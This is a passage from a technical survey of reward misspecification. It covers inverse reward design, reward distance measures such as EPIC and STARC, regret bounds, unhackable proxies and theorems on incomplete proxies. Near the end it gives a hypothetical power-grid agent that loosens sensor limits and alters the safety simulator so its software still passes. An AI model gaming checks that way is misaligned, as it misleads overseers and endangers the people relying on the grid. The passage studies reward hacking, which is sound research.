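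With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 higher than that of the common state because the reward of 100 is only one step away. A conflation of 3% therefore raises its proxy reward from −1 to about 1.94. Under the proxy, staying there earns 1.94 per step, while going round earns about 1.00, so the agent stays and gets the lowest possible true reward. A conflation of slightly over 2% is enough to cause this here. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has the same effect once M is large enough and ε small enough.

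Their formal results on why rewards conflate means and ends concern rewards learned from people's choices. They say hand-written rewards may often do this too, because designers reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. They also acknowledge that real proxies are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Booth and colleagues observed a similar mistake in people. In their task, quenching thirst matters only because a thirsty agent can't eat. Every available algorithm could learn without shaping, but 97% of participants added some. Most (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was compared with the others, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The participant whose reward favoured endless drinking had reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry. An agent that keeps drinking is much like one that stays at the instrumental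 goal.

The formula for the Boltzmann-rational designer doesn't account for a habit like this, because a proxy's numbers affect it only through the behaviour they produce in training. This omission is harmless if the designer tests a conflated proxy, sees the agent get stuck and rejects the proxy. It is also harmless if the agent can't get stuck in the training environment, because the robot then learns nothing from the rewards for intermediate steps. But if she trusts her numbers, or stops testing before the agent gets stuck, the robot calculates that the proxy leads to endless drinking in training and infers that she probably wanted that.

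Repetition makes the error worse. The method in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* multiplies the likelihoods of separately written proxies, which is correct only if the designer's mistakes are independent. Suppose a designer who doesn't mind grass writes a proxy favouring the dirt route in each of five gardens like the two-route one. With β = 1, each proxy multiplies the odds that she dislikes grass by 7.4, so all five make them about 22,000 to 1. If a single habit produced all five proxies, they provide only about as much evidence as one, and the odds should be about 7.4 to 1.

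### How much error the inference can tolerate

Lowering β makes the robot less confident in what it infers. Ghosal and colleagues tested three ways of setting β, using simulated people who gave demonstrations, compared trajectories or stopped the robot in small grid worlds. One version of the robot assumed β = 1, another estimated β beforehand from 20 pieces of feedback the person gave about known rewards, and a third was given the correct value. When the feedback was very noisy, the robot that assumed β = 1 had much higher regret than the one that estimated β, which did about as well as the one given the correct value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

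They also prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the two-route garden, if a designer who doesn't mind grass mistakenly writes a proxy that favors the dirt route, the odds against her true grass weight rise steeply with β, as described earlier.

A companion result, that a low β is safe when the person makes no mistakes, does not hold in general. Its proof depends on the true reward then having the highest likelihood whatever β the robot assumes, but the normaliser also depends on the reward, and this is missing from the proof. If the true grass weight is −3 and the designer correctly writes a proxy for the dirt route, a weight of −30 has a higher likelihood at any positive β, as in the earlier example. The result can hold if every candidate has the same normaliser. The simulations are better evidence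 for preferring a low β.

None of this feedback was a written reward. To calibrate β for reward designers, researchers could give them a known objective and record the proxies they write, much as Booth and colleagues did. The estimate would apply to a new task only if the rewards for the two tasks used comparable units and the tasks were about equally difficult.

Skalse and Abate ask how much a person can differ from the assumed model before the inferred reward is far from the true one. They use a distance (discussed in the next section) that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. Their result covers models that predict the same behaviour for two rewards only when the distance between them is zero. For such a model, they prove that the inferred reward stays within a distance ε of the true one if and only if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for some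 reward within ε of the true one. An ε of 0.1 allows the reward to change by about 10% of the size of its standardised form, not counting changes that don't affect the ranking.

The person's mistakes are therefore tolerable only if they look like the choices of someone who behaves as the model assumes but wants something slightly different. A designer whose proxy makes the agent drink forever doesn't meet this condition, because the closest match in the model is a designer who wants the agent to drink. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

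The theorem covers people whose behaviour the robot observes in full, so it doesn't directly apply to written proxies. A proxy gives no evidence about terrain missing from training, so even with a perfect model of the designer, inverse reward design can't guarantee that the reward it infers is close to the true one. The theorem is most relevant to the parts of the reward that training does cover, where the posterior is most confident.

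Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a robot can't determine both the designer model and the reward from a single set of data if its only other guide is a preference for explanations that are simple overall. The ambiguity between β and the scale of the reward is a small instance of this problem. Calibration avoids it because the researchers already know the reward they give the designer.

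### The case for the model as an approximation

The best argument for the Boltzmann-rational designer is that the same formula works for many kinds of evidence. Ghosal and colleagues credit Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) with showing that demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, emergency stops and written proxies can all count as choices from a set of options. A grounding function maps each option to trajectories, and the person is exponentially more likely to choose options whose trajectories have a higher true return. For a written reward, the options are the available proxies, and the grounding function maps each proxy to the behaviour it produces in training. The robot can then combine a proxy with later corrections in a single posterior, and work out which kind of feedback to ask for next.

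On this view, the formula only has to be accurate enough to improve on taking the proxy literally, even if designers don't draw proxies from an exponential distribution. Ghosal and colleagues provide some support for this. They simulated people with systematic biases, such as paying too little attention to future rewards, and found that the formula still led to better inferences when the robot estimated β from the person's feedback. They report the same result from a study with real people.

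The defence works only if each part of the description is roughly right for reward designers. The options should be the proxies the designer considered, and the grounding function should reflect the learner she tested. When the robot combines several kinds of feedback, it also needs to know how reliable each kind is compared with the others. Rescaling the reward changes every β by the same factor, so the ratios between them still matter. If the robot trusts written proxies ten times as much as corrections, but designers are more reliable when they correct a robot, the proxy will outweigh corrections that should have overruled it.

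A low β gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. At β = 0.1, each of the mistaken dirt-route proxies shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.2, but after 50 gardens the odds reach 22,000 to 1, the same as after five gardens at β = 1. To correct the error, the robot would need a model of the designer's habit or evidence from a different source, such as her reaction when she sees the robot stay off the grass.

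## What it could mean for two rewards to be close

How far a designer's mistakes take her proxy from the true reward depends on how we measure distance. Researchers have proposed several measures, which give conflicting results even for very simple rewards.

The garden can show where they disagree. Suppose the robot makes one choice among routes A (four squares of dirt), B (two of grass) and C (one of dirt and one of lava). The true weights are −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and −4 for lava, so the routes are worth −4, −6 and −5, leaving out the target as before. Four pairs of rewards will serve as test cases:

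- **Scaled:** the true reward, and the same reward multiplied by 1,000.
- **Reversed:** the true reward shrunk to a thousandth of its size, and the negative of that.
- **Shaped:** the true reward, and a version that adds 2 points for each step towards the target and subtracts 2 for each step away.
- **Mild lava:** the true reward, and a proxy with lava at −1 instead of −4.

### Differences in the numbers

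The simplest measure is the largest difference between the two rewards on any square. This can be large even when both rewards rank every policy in the same order, as with the scaled pair, which differs by 3,996 on lava. It can also be tiny when the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, as with the reversed pair, which never differs by more than 0.008. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two kinds of case against the L₂ distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* raises the same objection and asks for a measure that is small if and only if the two rewards are similar in some relevant sense.

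In the reversed pair, a robot that follows the negative reward takes route B instead of route A and loses only 0.002 points. A small difference on every square limits the loss, because each step can add only a little to the error. This makes the objection weaker than it looks, but 0.002 points is also the whole gap between the best route and the worst. If a point were worth a dollar, the designer could ignore the loss. Usually, though, points have no fixed meaning, and she could have expressed the same wishes in units a thousand times larger. The loss is then informative only as a share of the gap between the best and worst routes, so a useful distance has to put both rewards on a common scale.

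### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Potential-based shaping, like positive scaling, doesn't change the ranking of policies. To shape a reward, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. The discount factor γ is 1 in the garden.

In the shaped test case, the potential is −2 times the number of steps to the target. Suppose the robot starts three steps away. Routes B and C take three steps towards the target and gain 6 points. Route A takes four steps towards it and one away, so it gains 8 − 2 = 6 points. Every route gains the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. If the designer had added the bonus for steps towards the target without the penalty for steps away, route A would have gained 8 points, and a robot with enough time could have collected points by walking back and forth.

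*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Adding anything else to the reward changes the best policies for some combination of reward and environment.

Another harmless change is possible if the reward can depend on where a move leads. When a move's outcome is random, the designer can shift reward between outcomes without affecting expected returns, as long as the average stays the same. When every move succeeds, she can assign any reward to outcomes that never occur. This change, shaping and positive scaling are the adjustments that preserve the whole ranking in the result of Skalse and Abate described earlier.

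### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to ignore scale and shaping. The first step replaces each reward with a standard form:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for random states and actions, and E for the average over them. Raising the potential of s lowers both the reward for leaving s and the average r(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for exact opposites.

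The scaled and shaped pairs have a distance of 0, and the reversed pair has a distance of 1. For the mild-lava pair, the distance depends on the coverage distribution. The garden's reward depends only on the square the robot enters, so the standard form is the reward minus its average, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of weights. The distance is 0.64 if dirt, grass and lava are equally common, 0.33 with the proportions of the Lavaland test maps, which had 5% lava, and 0 if there is no lava.

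Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to expose this weakness. It matches the true reward of a maze task except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 when the coverage distribution came from an expert's runs, which never go near that spot. The distance was 0.017 with random movement and 0.397 with a mixture of expert and random movement, which often got round the wall and then wandered. Agents trained on Mirage scored about −30 on the true reward, while agents trained on the true reward scored about −5. For less contrived rewards, the distance changed by less than a factor of two between these coverage distributions.

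EPIC does not depend on how the environment responds to actions, which is useful when the deployment environment is unknown. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid, Path and Cliff, that share a best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to stay away from a square with a penalty of 4. A test in which the agent never slips would not distinguish the two rewards, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits regret, even in unseen environments, if the coverage distribution includes the moves that the best policies make.

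This independence has a drawback, because the standard form averages over moves that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be badly wrong on such moves, since its training data never included them. It proposes DARD, a distance that takes the environment's transitions into account. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards with opposite rankings can have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 0. In the garden, two opposed rewards could both assign the same huge, irregular values to impossible jumps between distant squares. If the coverage distribution includes those jumps, as it does in their version of EPIC, the shared values dominate the correlation. Skalse and colleagues show that impossible moves can distort DARD too.

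### STARC and the angle between rewards

Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). A STARC distance removes the effects of shaping and of shifting reward between outcomes from each reward, divides each result by its size, and measures the difference between the two. One way to do the first step is to fix any policy π, compute its value V(s) from each state under the given reward, and replace the reward of each move with the average of r(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states s′.

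Suppose π picks one of the three routes at random. Its expected return is −5 under the true reward and −4 under the mild-lava proxy. Subtracting these values from the routes' returns leaves (1, −1, 0) for routes A, B and C under the true reward and (0, −2, 2) under the proxy. Dividing each list by its L₂ norm gives (0.71, −0.71, 0) and (0, −0.71, 0.71), and the L₂ distance between them is 1. The scaled and shaped pairs again have a distance of 0, and the reversed pair has the maximum distance of 2.

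In a garden with only routes A and B, the mild-lava pair has a distance of 0, because both rewards reduce to the same comparison between dirt and grass. A STARC distance is defined for one environment. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, since anyone interested in another environment can compute the distance with that environment's transitions. That works for someone who can simulate the deployment environment, but it doesn't help a designer who has never thought of lava.

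In return, the guarantees are stronger than EPIC's. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Those constants depend on the environment, and the theorems do not guarantee that they are small.

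Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Distance was harder to measure in a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate it from samples. They estimated a distance of about 0.9 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, and about 1.7 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates put five rewards in the expected order but were too inaccurate to support a guarantee.

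*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure from the same family that is easier to picture. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of each entry times the reward for that action in that state, just as it was the weighted sum of feature expectations. The occupancy measures of all policies, plotted as points, fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in which returns rise. Karwowski and colleagues project both rewards onto the space that the solid spans and measure the angle between the projections.

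In the garden, a policy amounts to three route probabilities that add up to 1, so the solid is a flat triangle. The projected rewards are the same lists as before, (1, −1, 0) and (0, −2, 2), and the angle between them is 60°. The reversed pair is at 180°. If the true lava weight were −100, the angle to the mild-lava proxy would be 149°, so the two rewards would be nearly opposed even though they agree exactly on dirt and grass. The angle counts every route equally, even one the robot has never taken, so two rewards can be similar on the routes it usually takes and still point in very different directions.

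But a large angle doesn't always mean bad behaviour. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. If the values are evenly spaced, these rewards are also 60° apart, but the agent goes to A and has no regret. It goes wrong only if A becomes unreachable. STARC distances are strict because they cover comparisons between all policies, including bad ones.

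### Correlation on familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think that a definition of a reasonable proxy should require less. They argue that designers usually imagine some distribution of behaviour and write a reward that captures their aims under that distribution. For example, someone who wants shorter commutes might reward a high average speed, because higher speeds are associated with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

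Their definition starts from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary drivers. For each state and action that the base policy visits, it measures how many standard deviations the proxy reward and the true reward are above or below their averages. The average product of these two numbers is the correlation, and a proxy qualifies if the correlation is positive. The reversed reward does not qualify, however small its numbers are. The proxy can have any value for states and actions that the base policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this an advantage over definitions that limit the difference between the rewards everywhere, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy is very wrong in some states.

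Suppose the base policy takes routes A and B in 49% of runs each and route C in 2%. Each run lasts five steps, and the robot waits on the target if it arrives early. The correlation for the mild-lava pair is 0.99, even though a robot that maximises the proxy takes the lava route every time. The shaped proxy leads to perfect behaviour, but its correlation is only 0.50 because shaping changes the reward of individual steps.

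Correlating the returns of whole runs avoids that problem when all runs share a starting state and an ending state. Gleave and colleagues found that this method fails when the starting state is random, because shaping can then push the distance to either extreme.

### Agreement in behaviour

Closeness in tested behaviour, introduced earlier, can apply to any environment where a robot that plans with the proxy has low regret. Unlike the other measures, this one depends on which reward is the proxy. If the true reward is equal for routes A and B and the proxy is higher for A, the robot takes A and has no regret. If the true reward is higher for A and the proxy is equal for both, the robot may take B and have some regret.

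The table shows which kinds of closeness imply which others. M is one environment, EPIC's coverage distribution includes every move, and the base policy visits only part of M. "If stakes are large" means that the true reward, once standardised for the measure being used, varies much more than the two rewards differ.

| If this holds | Small difference everywhere | Small EPIC distance | Small STARC distance or angle in M | High correlation under the base policy | Low regret in M |
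|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference everywhere | – | If stakes are large | If stakes are large | If stakes are large | In points |
| Small EPIC distance | No | – | Only if exactly 0 | No | Relative to the reward's overall size |
| Small STARC distance or angle in M | No | No | – | No | Yes, up to a constant |
| High correlation under the base policy | No | No | No | – | No |
| Low regret in M | No | No | No | No | – |

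The entries for correlation assume that the robot is free to leave the base policy's usual routes. A later section describes guarantees for agents that stay near those routes.

Inverse reward design assumes only the closeness in the last row, with the training environment as M, and only as a tendency. The formula of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measures a loss in points, not as a share of the reward at stake. If the true reward is the shrunken one in the reversed pair, β = 1, and equally many proxies favor routes A and B, a designer who wants the dirt would write a proxy that favors the grass 49.95% of the time. Under STARC, the shrunken reward and its negative are complete opposites, but in this model the designer confuses them almost half the time.

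In inverse reward design, the proxy depends on the training environment. Marklund and colleagues, in their work on consequentialist objectives, instead assume that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* allows the true reward to have features that the proxy lacks, in which case the difference between the two lists of weights is undefined.

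When the lists do match, the assumption still restricts them very little, as the lava weight shows. Suppose the training garden has only routes A and B, the true lava weight is −4, and the designer writes −4 + D for lava and gets everything else right. As before, the untested weight affects neither the robot's behaviour in training nor the probability of the proxy. D, which is also the largest numerical difference between the two rewards, can therefore be 0, 3 or a million. If the true lava weight can vary as well, the angle between the rewards in the three-route garden can be anything from 0° to just under 180°, and the designer's tests would give the same results in every case.

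## When full optimisation of a close proxy goes wrong

Even perfect optimisation of a proxy reward does limited harm if the proxy is almost right everywhere. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ by at most ε at every state and action. An agent that follows the best policy for the proxy over H steps then has a regret of at most 2εH. The designer loses this guarantee if she knows only something weaker, for instance that the errors are small on average, or that the proxy includes most of what she cares about.

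### Errors that are small everywhere

The proof is short. Write J*(π) for the expected true return of a policy π and J̃(π) for its expected proxy return. The two rewards differ by at most ε at each step, so J*(π) and J̃(π) differ by at most εH, whatever the policy. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̃ the best for the proxy. The regret of π̃ splits into three parts:

J*(π*) − J*(π̃) = [J*(π*) − J̃(π*)] + [J̃(π*) − J̃(π̃)] + [J̃(π̃) − J*(π̃)]

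The first and last brackets are each at most εH. The middle one is at most zero, because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̃. The sum is therefore at most 2εH.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the regret can reach 2 points but no more. Suppose each step has a true reward of 0.01 on one 100-step route and −0.01 on another, while the proxy gives 0 everywhere. The proxy is never off by more than 0.01, but it scores both routes equally, so an agent optimising it may take the second route and get −1 instead of 1.

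The proof does not depend on the environment's dynamics or the agent's capability. If the agent's proxy return is δ below the best possible, its regret is at most 2εH + δ.

Whether ε is small depends on how much the agent can earn per step, which may be much less than the largest reward. In the earlier example from Marklund and colleagues, a slight conflation of means and ends raises the reward of the instrumental goal from −1 to about 1.94. That error of 2.94 is small compared with the terminal goal's reward of 100, but about three times the 0.97 per step that the best policy earns. The theorem allows a regret of up to 5.88 per step, and the actual regret is 1.97.

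The word "every" makes the premise demanding. If the designer gives lava a weight of −1 and its true weight is −4, then ε is at least 3, even if only one square in a million is lava and she never finds the error in testing.

### Errors that are small on average

Tests and data sets are better suited to measuring average errors. Suppose the robot again chooses once among route A (worth −4), route B (−6) and the lava route C (−5). The proxy scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of −2 because it penalises lava too little. If 2% of the runs in a data set take route C, the proxy's mean squared error on those data is 0.02 × 3² = 0.18. If only one run in a million does, the error is 0.000009. In both cases, a robot that maximises the proxy takes route C every time, with a regret of 1.

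However small the average error is, it doesn't by itself rule out this regret, because the mistake may be on a route so rare that it barely adds to the average. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that, in general, low training error on a reward learned from data does not ensure low regret. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it moves the agent away from the behaviour in the data and towards whatever the proxy overrates.

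A bound on regret therefore also needs to include how well the data cover the agent's eventual behaviour. One measure is the coverage coefficient K. For each action, divide the policy's probability of taking it by the action's frequency in the data, then average these ratios over the policy's own choices. For a robot that always takes route C, K is 50 if the route makes up 2% of the data, and a million if it makes up one run in a million. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

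average error under the policy ≤ √(K × mean squared error in the data)

In the garden, this is √(50 × 0.18) = 3 in the first case and √(1,000,000 × 0.000009) = 3 in the second, which equals the proxy's error on route C. Replacing εH with these averages in the three-part proof shows that the regret is at most the sum of two such square roots, one for the best policy and one for the policy the robot follows.

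The square root can't be improved in general. Suppose an action is worth D points less than the best one, makes up a fraction p of the data, and has a proxy score just over D points too high. The robot picks that action, so its regret is D. The mean squared error is about pD² and K is 1/p, so the square root of their product is also about D.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study choices of this kind, in which a learner sees a context, such as a prompt, and picks an action, such as a response. They prove a lower bound on regret for the case where the true reward may lie outside the set of rewards the learner can choose from. For any learning method, worst-case regret grows with the square root of the coverage coefficient times the error. The worst case is taken over all problems whose coefficient stays below a given limit, so a particular problem with poor coverage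 may be easier.

Some errors do no harm. If a reward model scores every response to one prompt two points too high, the best response still gets the highest score. Lee and colleagues therefore subtract the average score within each context before they measure the error, and their bounds on regret use this centred error. They compare two ways of learning a reward, one that fits the scores themselves and one that fits only the differences between scores in the same context. The second method is unaffected by errors that shift every score in a context equally, but it can go badly wrong when the data contain few comparisons between the actions that matter.

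In one of their simulations, a little coverage nearly closed the gap between learning from differences and learning from scores. The simulation had eight actions in two groups of four, and which group was better depended on the context. When the rarer group made up 2% of the data in each context, learning from differences led to only 0.004 more regret than learning from scores. When the rarer group was missing from each context's data, the gap was 0.84. The learner that used scores could work out the missing values because each group appeared in some contexts and the values followed a linear pattern across contexts. A correct assumption about the form of the reward can therefore make up for missing data, but a designer who has never thought of lava can't make that assumption about it.

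### Proxies that never reverse a comparison

A designer might want more than low regret at the end of training, because learning algorithms often stop well short of the best policy and can jump suddenly from one kind of behaviour to another. She might want a proxy for which any policy change that increases the proxy reward also increases the true reward, or at least doesn't reduce it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues made this requirement precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. For a given environment and set of policies, two rewards are hackable if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie does not count as opposite orders, so an unhackable proxy may give equal returns to policies that the designer would rank differently.

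Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher proxy score requires cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

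Rounding the values can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the true values. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each of them 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though together they are worth only 2.5.

These cases are safe only if the robot chooses a definite set of rooms. If it can also act at random, the unhackable proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom can rank two policies in the wrong order. Cleaning the attic with probability 1/2, and otherwise doing nothing, has an expected proxy score of 0.5 and an expected true value of 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen for certain has a proxy score of 0 but a true value of 1.

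Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. Two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically, assuming the robot may use any policy, including random ones, and neither reward values all policies equally. The result still holds if the robot is limited to policies that are nearly optimal for one of the rewards, or nearly deterministic.

The proof treats rewards as directions in the space of occupancy measures, as before. If two rewards point in different directions, moving in some direction through that space raises one return and lowers the other. A policy that takes every action with positive probability has other policies around it in every possible direction, so switching to at least one of them has this effect. Such a pair of policies is enough to make the rewards hackable.

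The theorem covers even trivial differences between rewards. Suppose the designer writes −3.9 for lava instead of −4. Both rewards rank route A first, C second and B last, so a robot that maximises the proxy takes route A, with no regret. A robot that takes A with probability 0.525 and B otherwise has an expected return of −4.95 under both rewards. Always taking C returns −5 under the true reward and −4.9 under the proxy, so the true reward ranks the mixed policy above C, while the proxy ranks it below.

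The disagreement lowers the true return by only 0.05 points, and the earlier proof shows why the loss can't be much larger. If one policy has a higher proxy return than another, its true return can be lower by at most 2εH. The same limit applies to the first and last policies of a training run, so if the proxy return has risen overall, a series of small reversals can't add up to a larger loss.

For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. To find one, they gradually rotate the true reward towards a reward that ranks some pair of policies the other way. They stop when a pair first ties, which gives a proxy with a tie but no reversal. There may be few such proxies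 to choose from. In an environment with two states and two actions, the four deterministic policies can be ordered in 24 ways, but only 12 of these orders can be produced by a reward function. In each of the 12, only one pair of policies can be tied without making all four equal.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a reversal even if no learning algorithm would ever find the policies involved. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some elaborate policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but the robot is very unlikely to come across that policy in training. They suggest ignoring reversals in which the true reward drops by less than some threshold, or weighting each reversal by how likely it is to come up in training. They also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

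### Proxies that leave out something valuable

Forgetting the kitchen does limited damage because a kitchen can get only so dirty. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) look for conditions under which leaving something out of the proxy leads to unlimited losses.

In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only some combinations are feasible, and lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The person gives the robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it without limit.

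If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. Utility is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. At first the system may increase utility. If the first two rise to 5 while the others fall to 5, utility is 20. But maximising the proxy brings the four to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a utility of about 14.1.

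The loss stops there because, under this constraint, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources rather than free them. Losses can be unlimited only if lowering an attribute always frees resources. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of the model, gives an example that meets this condition. The two features are happiness x and beauty y, utility is x + y, and the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the proxy counts only happiness and beauty can't fall below 0, the robot ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. If beauty can fall to −10, the robot lowers it to −10 to raise happiness by another 0.07, and utility drops to about −5.7. Lowering the bound further can make the final utility arbitrarily low.

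The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the exact condition for this. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u, ignoring the attributes' lower bounds, must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. This condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every attribute it omits and every u, optimisation brings utility below u at some point whenever that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

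For any u, the set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, the robot can lower the missing attribute a little and raise one that the proxy counts. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set and its utility is below u. A robot that fully optimises the proxy will eventually reach a proxy score at least as high as the new state's, and utility will then be below u too.

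An incomplete proxy can be harmless when the condition fails. In another of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy counts only y. The robot gains one unit of y for each unit of x it gives up, and y is worth twice as much, so the same state maximises both the proxy and the true utility.

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong explanation for why proxies fail. In one respect it is too weak, because the theorem concerns what happens when the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. In the happiness example with a lower bound of 0, if both features start at 2, utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Using the proxy leaves the person better off even though compactness holds.

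In another respect, compactness is too strong, because it excludes any utility function that has a minimum. Neth maps the utility in the example into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two states. Compactness no longer holds, but the robot behaves as before and ends in a state just as low in the person's ranking. Compactness therefore can't be what makes the proxy fail, because it depends on which numbers someone assigns to the states.

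Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Full optimisation of the proxy then fails to reach any of these states. Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is now above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Full optimisation then leaves the person worse off than before.

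A university department that counts publications could satisfy Actual Balance. It might gain by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if no number of papers could make up for reducing their significance to the minimum, a department that fully optimised its count would do worse research than it does now.

Both conditions are easier to accept than compactness, because Actual Balance depends only on how the person ranks states, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. But Actual Balance leaves little to prove. Optimisation drives the unmentioned features to their minimum, and Actual Balance states that any outcome with one of them at its minimum is worse than the present. Under the critique, the result therefore depends on the empirical question of whether the things people fail to measure matter that much, which is more useful to a designer with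 a particular proxy than the question of whether a set is compact.

Neth also measures the size of the failure in two ways. Ideal proxy loss, or regret, is the gap between the best feasible state and the one the proxy leads to. Actual proxy loss compares the final state with the starting state. In the happiness example, the ideal loss is about 2.4 from any start. The actual loss is 1.75 if both features start at 3 and −0.25 (a gain) if they start at 2. A proxy can therefore have high regret and still be worth using.

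All these results concern a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can do well by changing the proxy as the world changes. As Neth describes the method, the proxy always includes the features to which utility is most and least sensitive, and the robot keeps the others constant. Neth objects that this requires the person to measure every feature and its effect on utility, when the person used a proxy because these were difficult to measure.

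Inverse reward design is a different way to avoid this problem, because its robot doesn't take the fixed proxy literally. But it works only if some of the candidate rewards depend on the missing attribute.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

In their paper on consequentialist objectives, Marklund and colleagues try to show, without assuming that resources are limited, that incomplete proxies are dangerous when a very capable agent optimises them. The agent in their model knows its environment exactly and always finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on outcomes, and an outcome can be a whole history of events. The true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1.

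They define catastrophe relative to two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with a random control program mostly falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows its environment but maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's. Such an agent might make the world uninhabitable for people. A result is catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V₀ and a point slightly above V̄.

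Suppose an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy reward penalises power cuts and failed safety simulations. Most cuts happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit and the system shuts down to protect itself. The agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. A less capable agent would rarely get a change accepted. The designer could rule out this trick once she thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many tricks to list in advance.

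Their theorem has three main premises:

- Given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts.
- The true reward is independent of what the agent can achieve in that environment.
- The true reward of each outcome is a separate random draw from the same distribution, so knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other.

If the agent avoids catastrophe under these conditions, the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy satisfies

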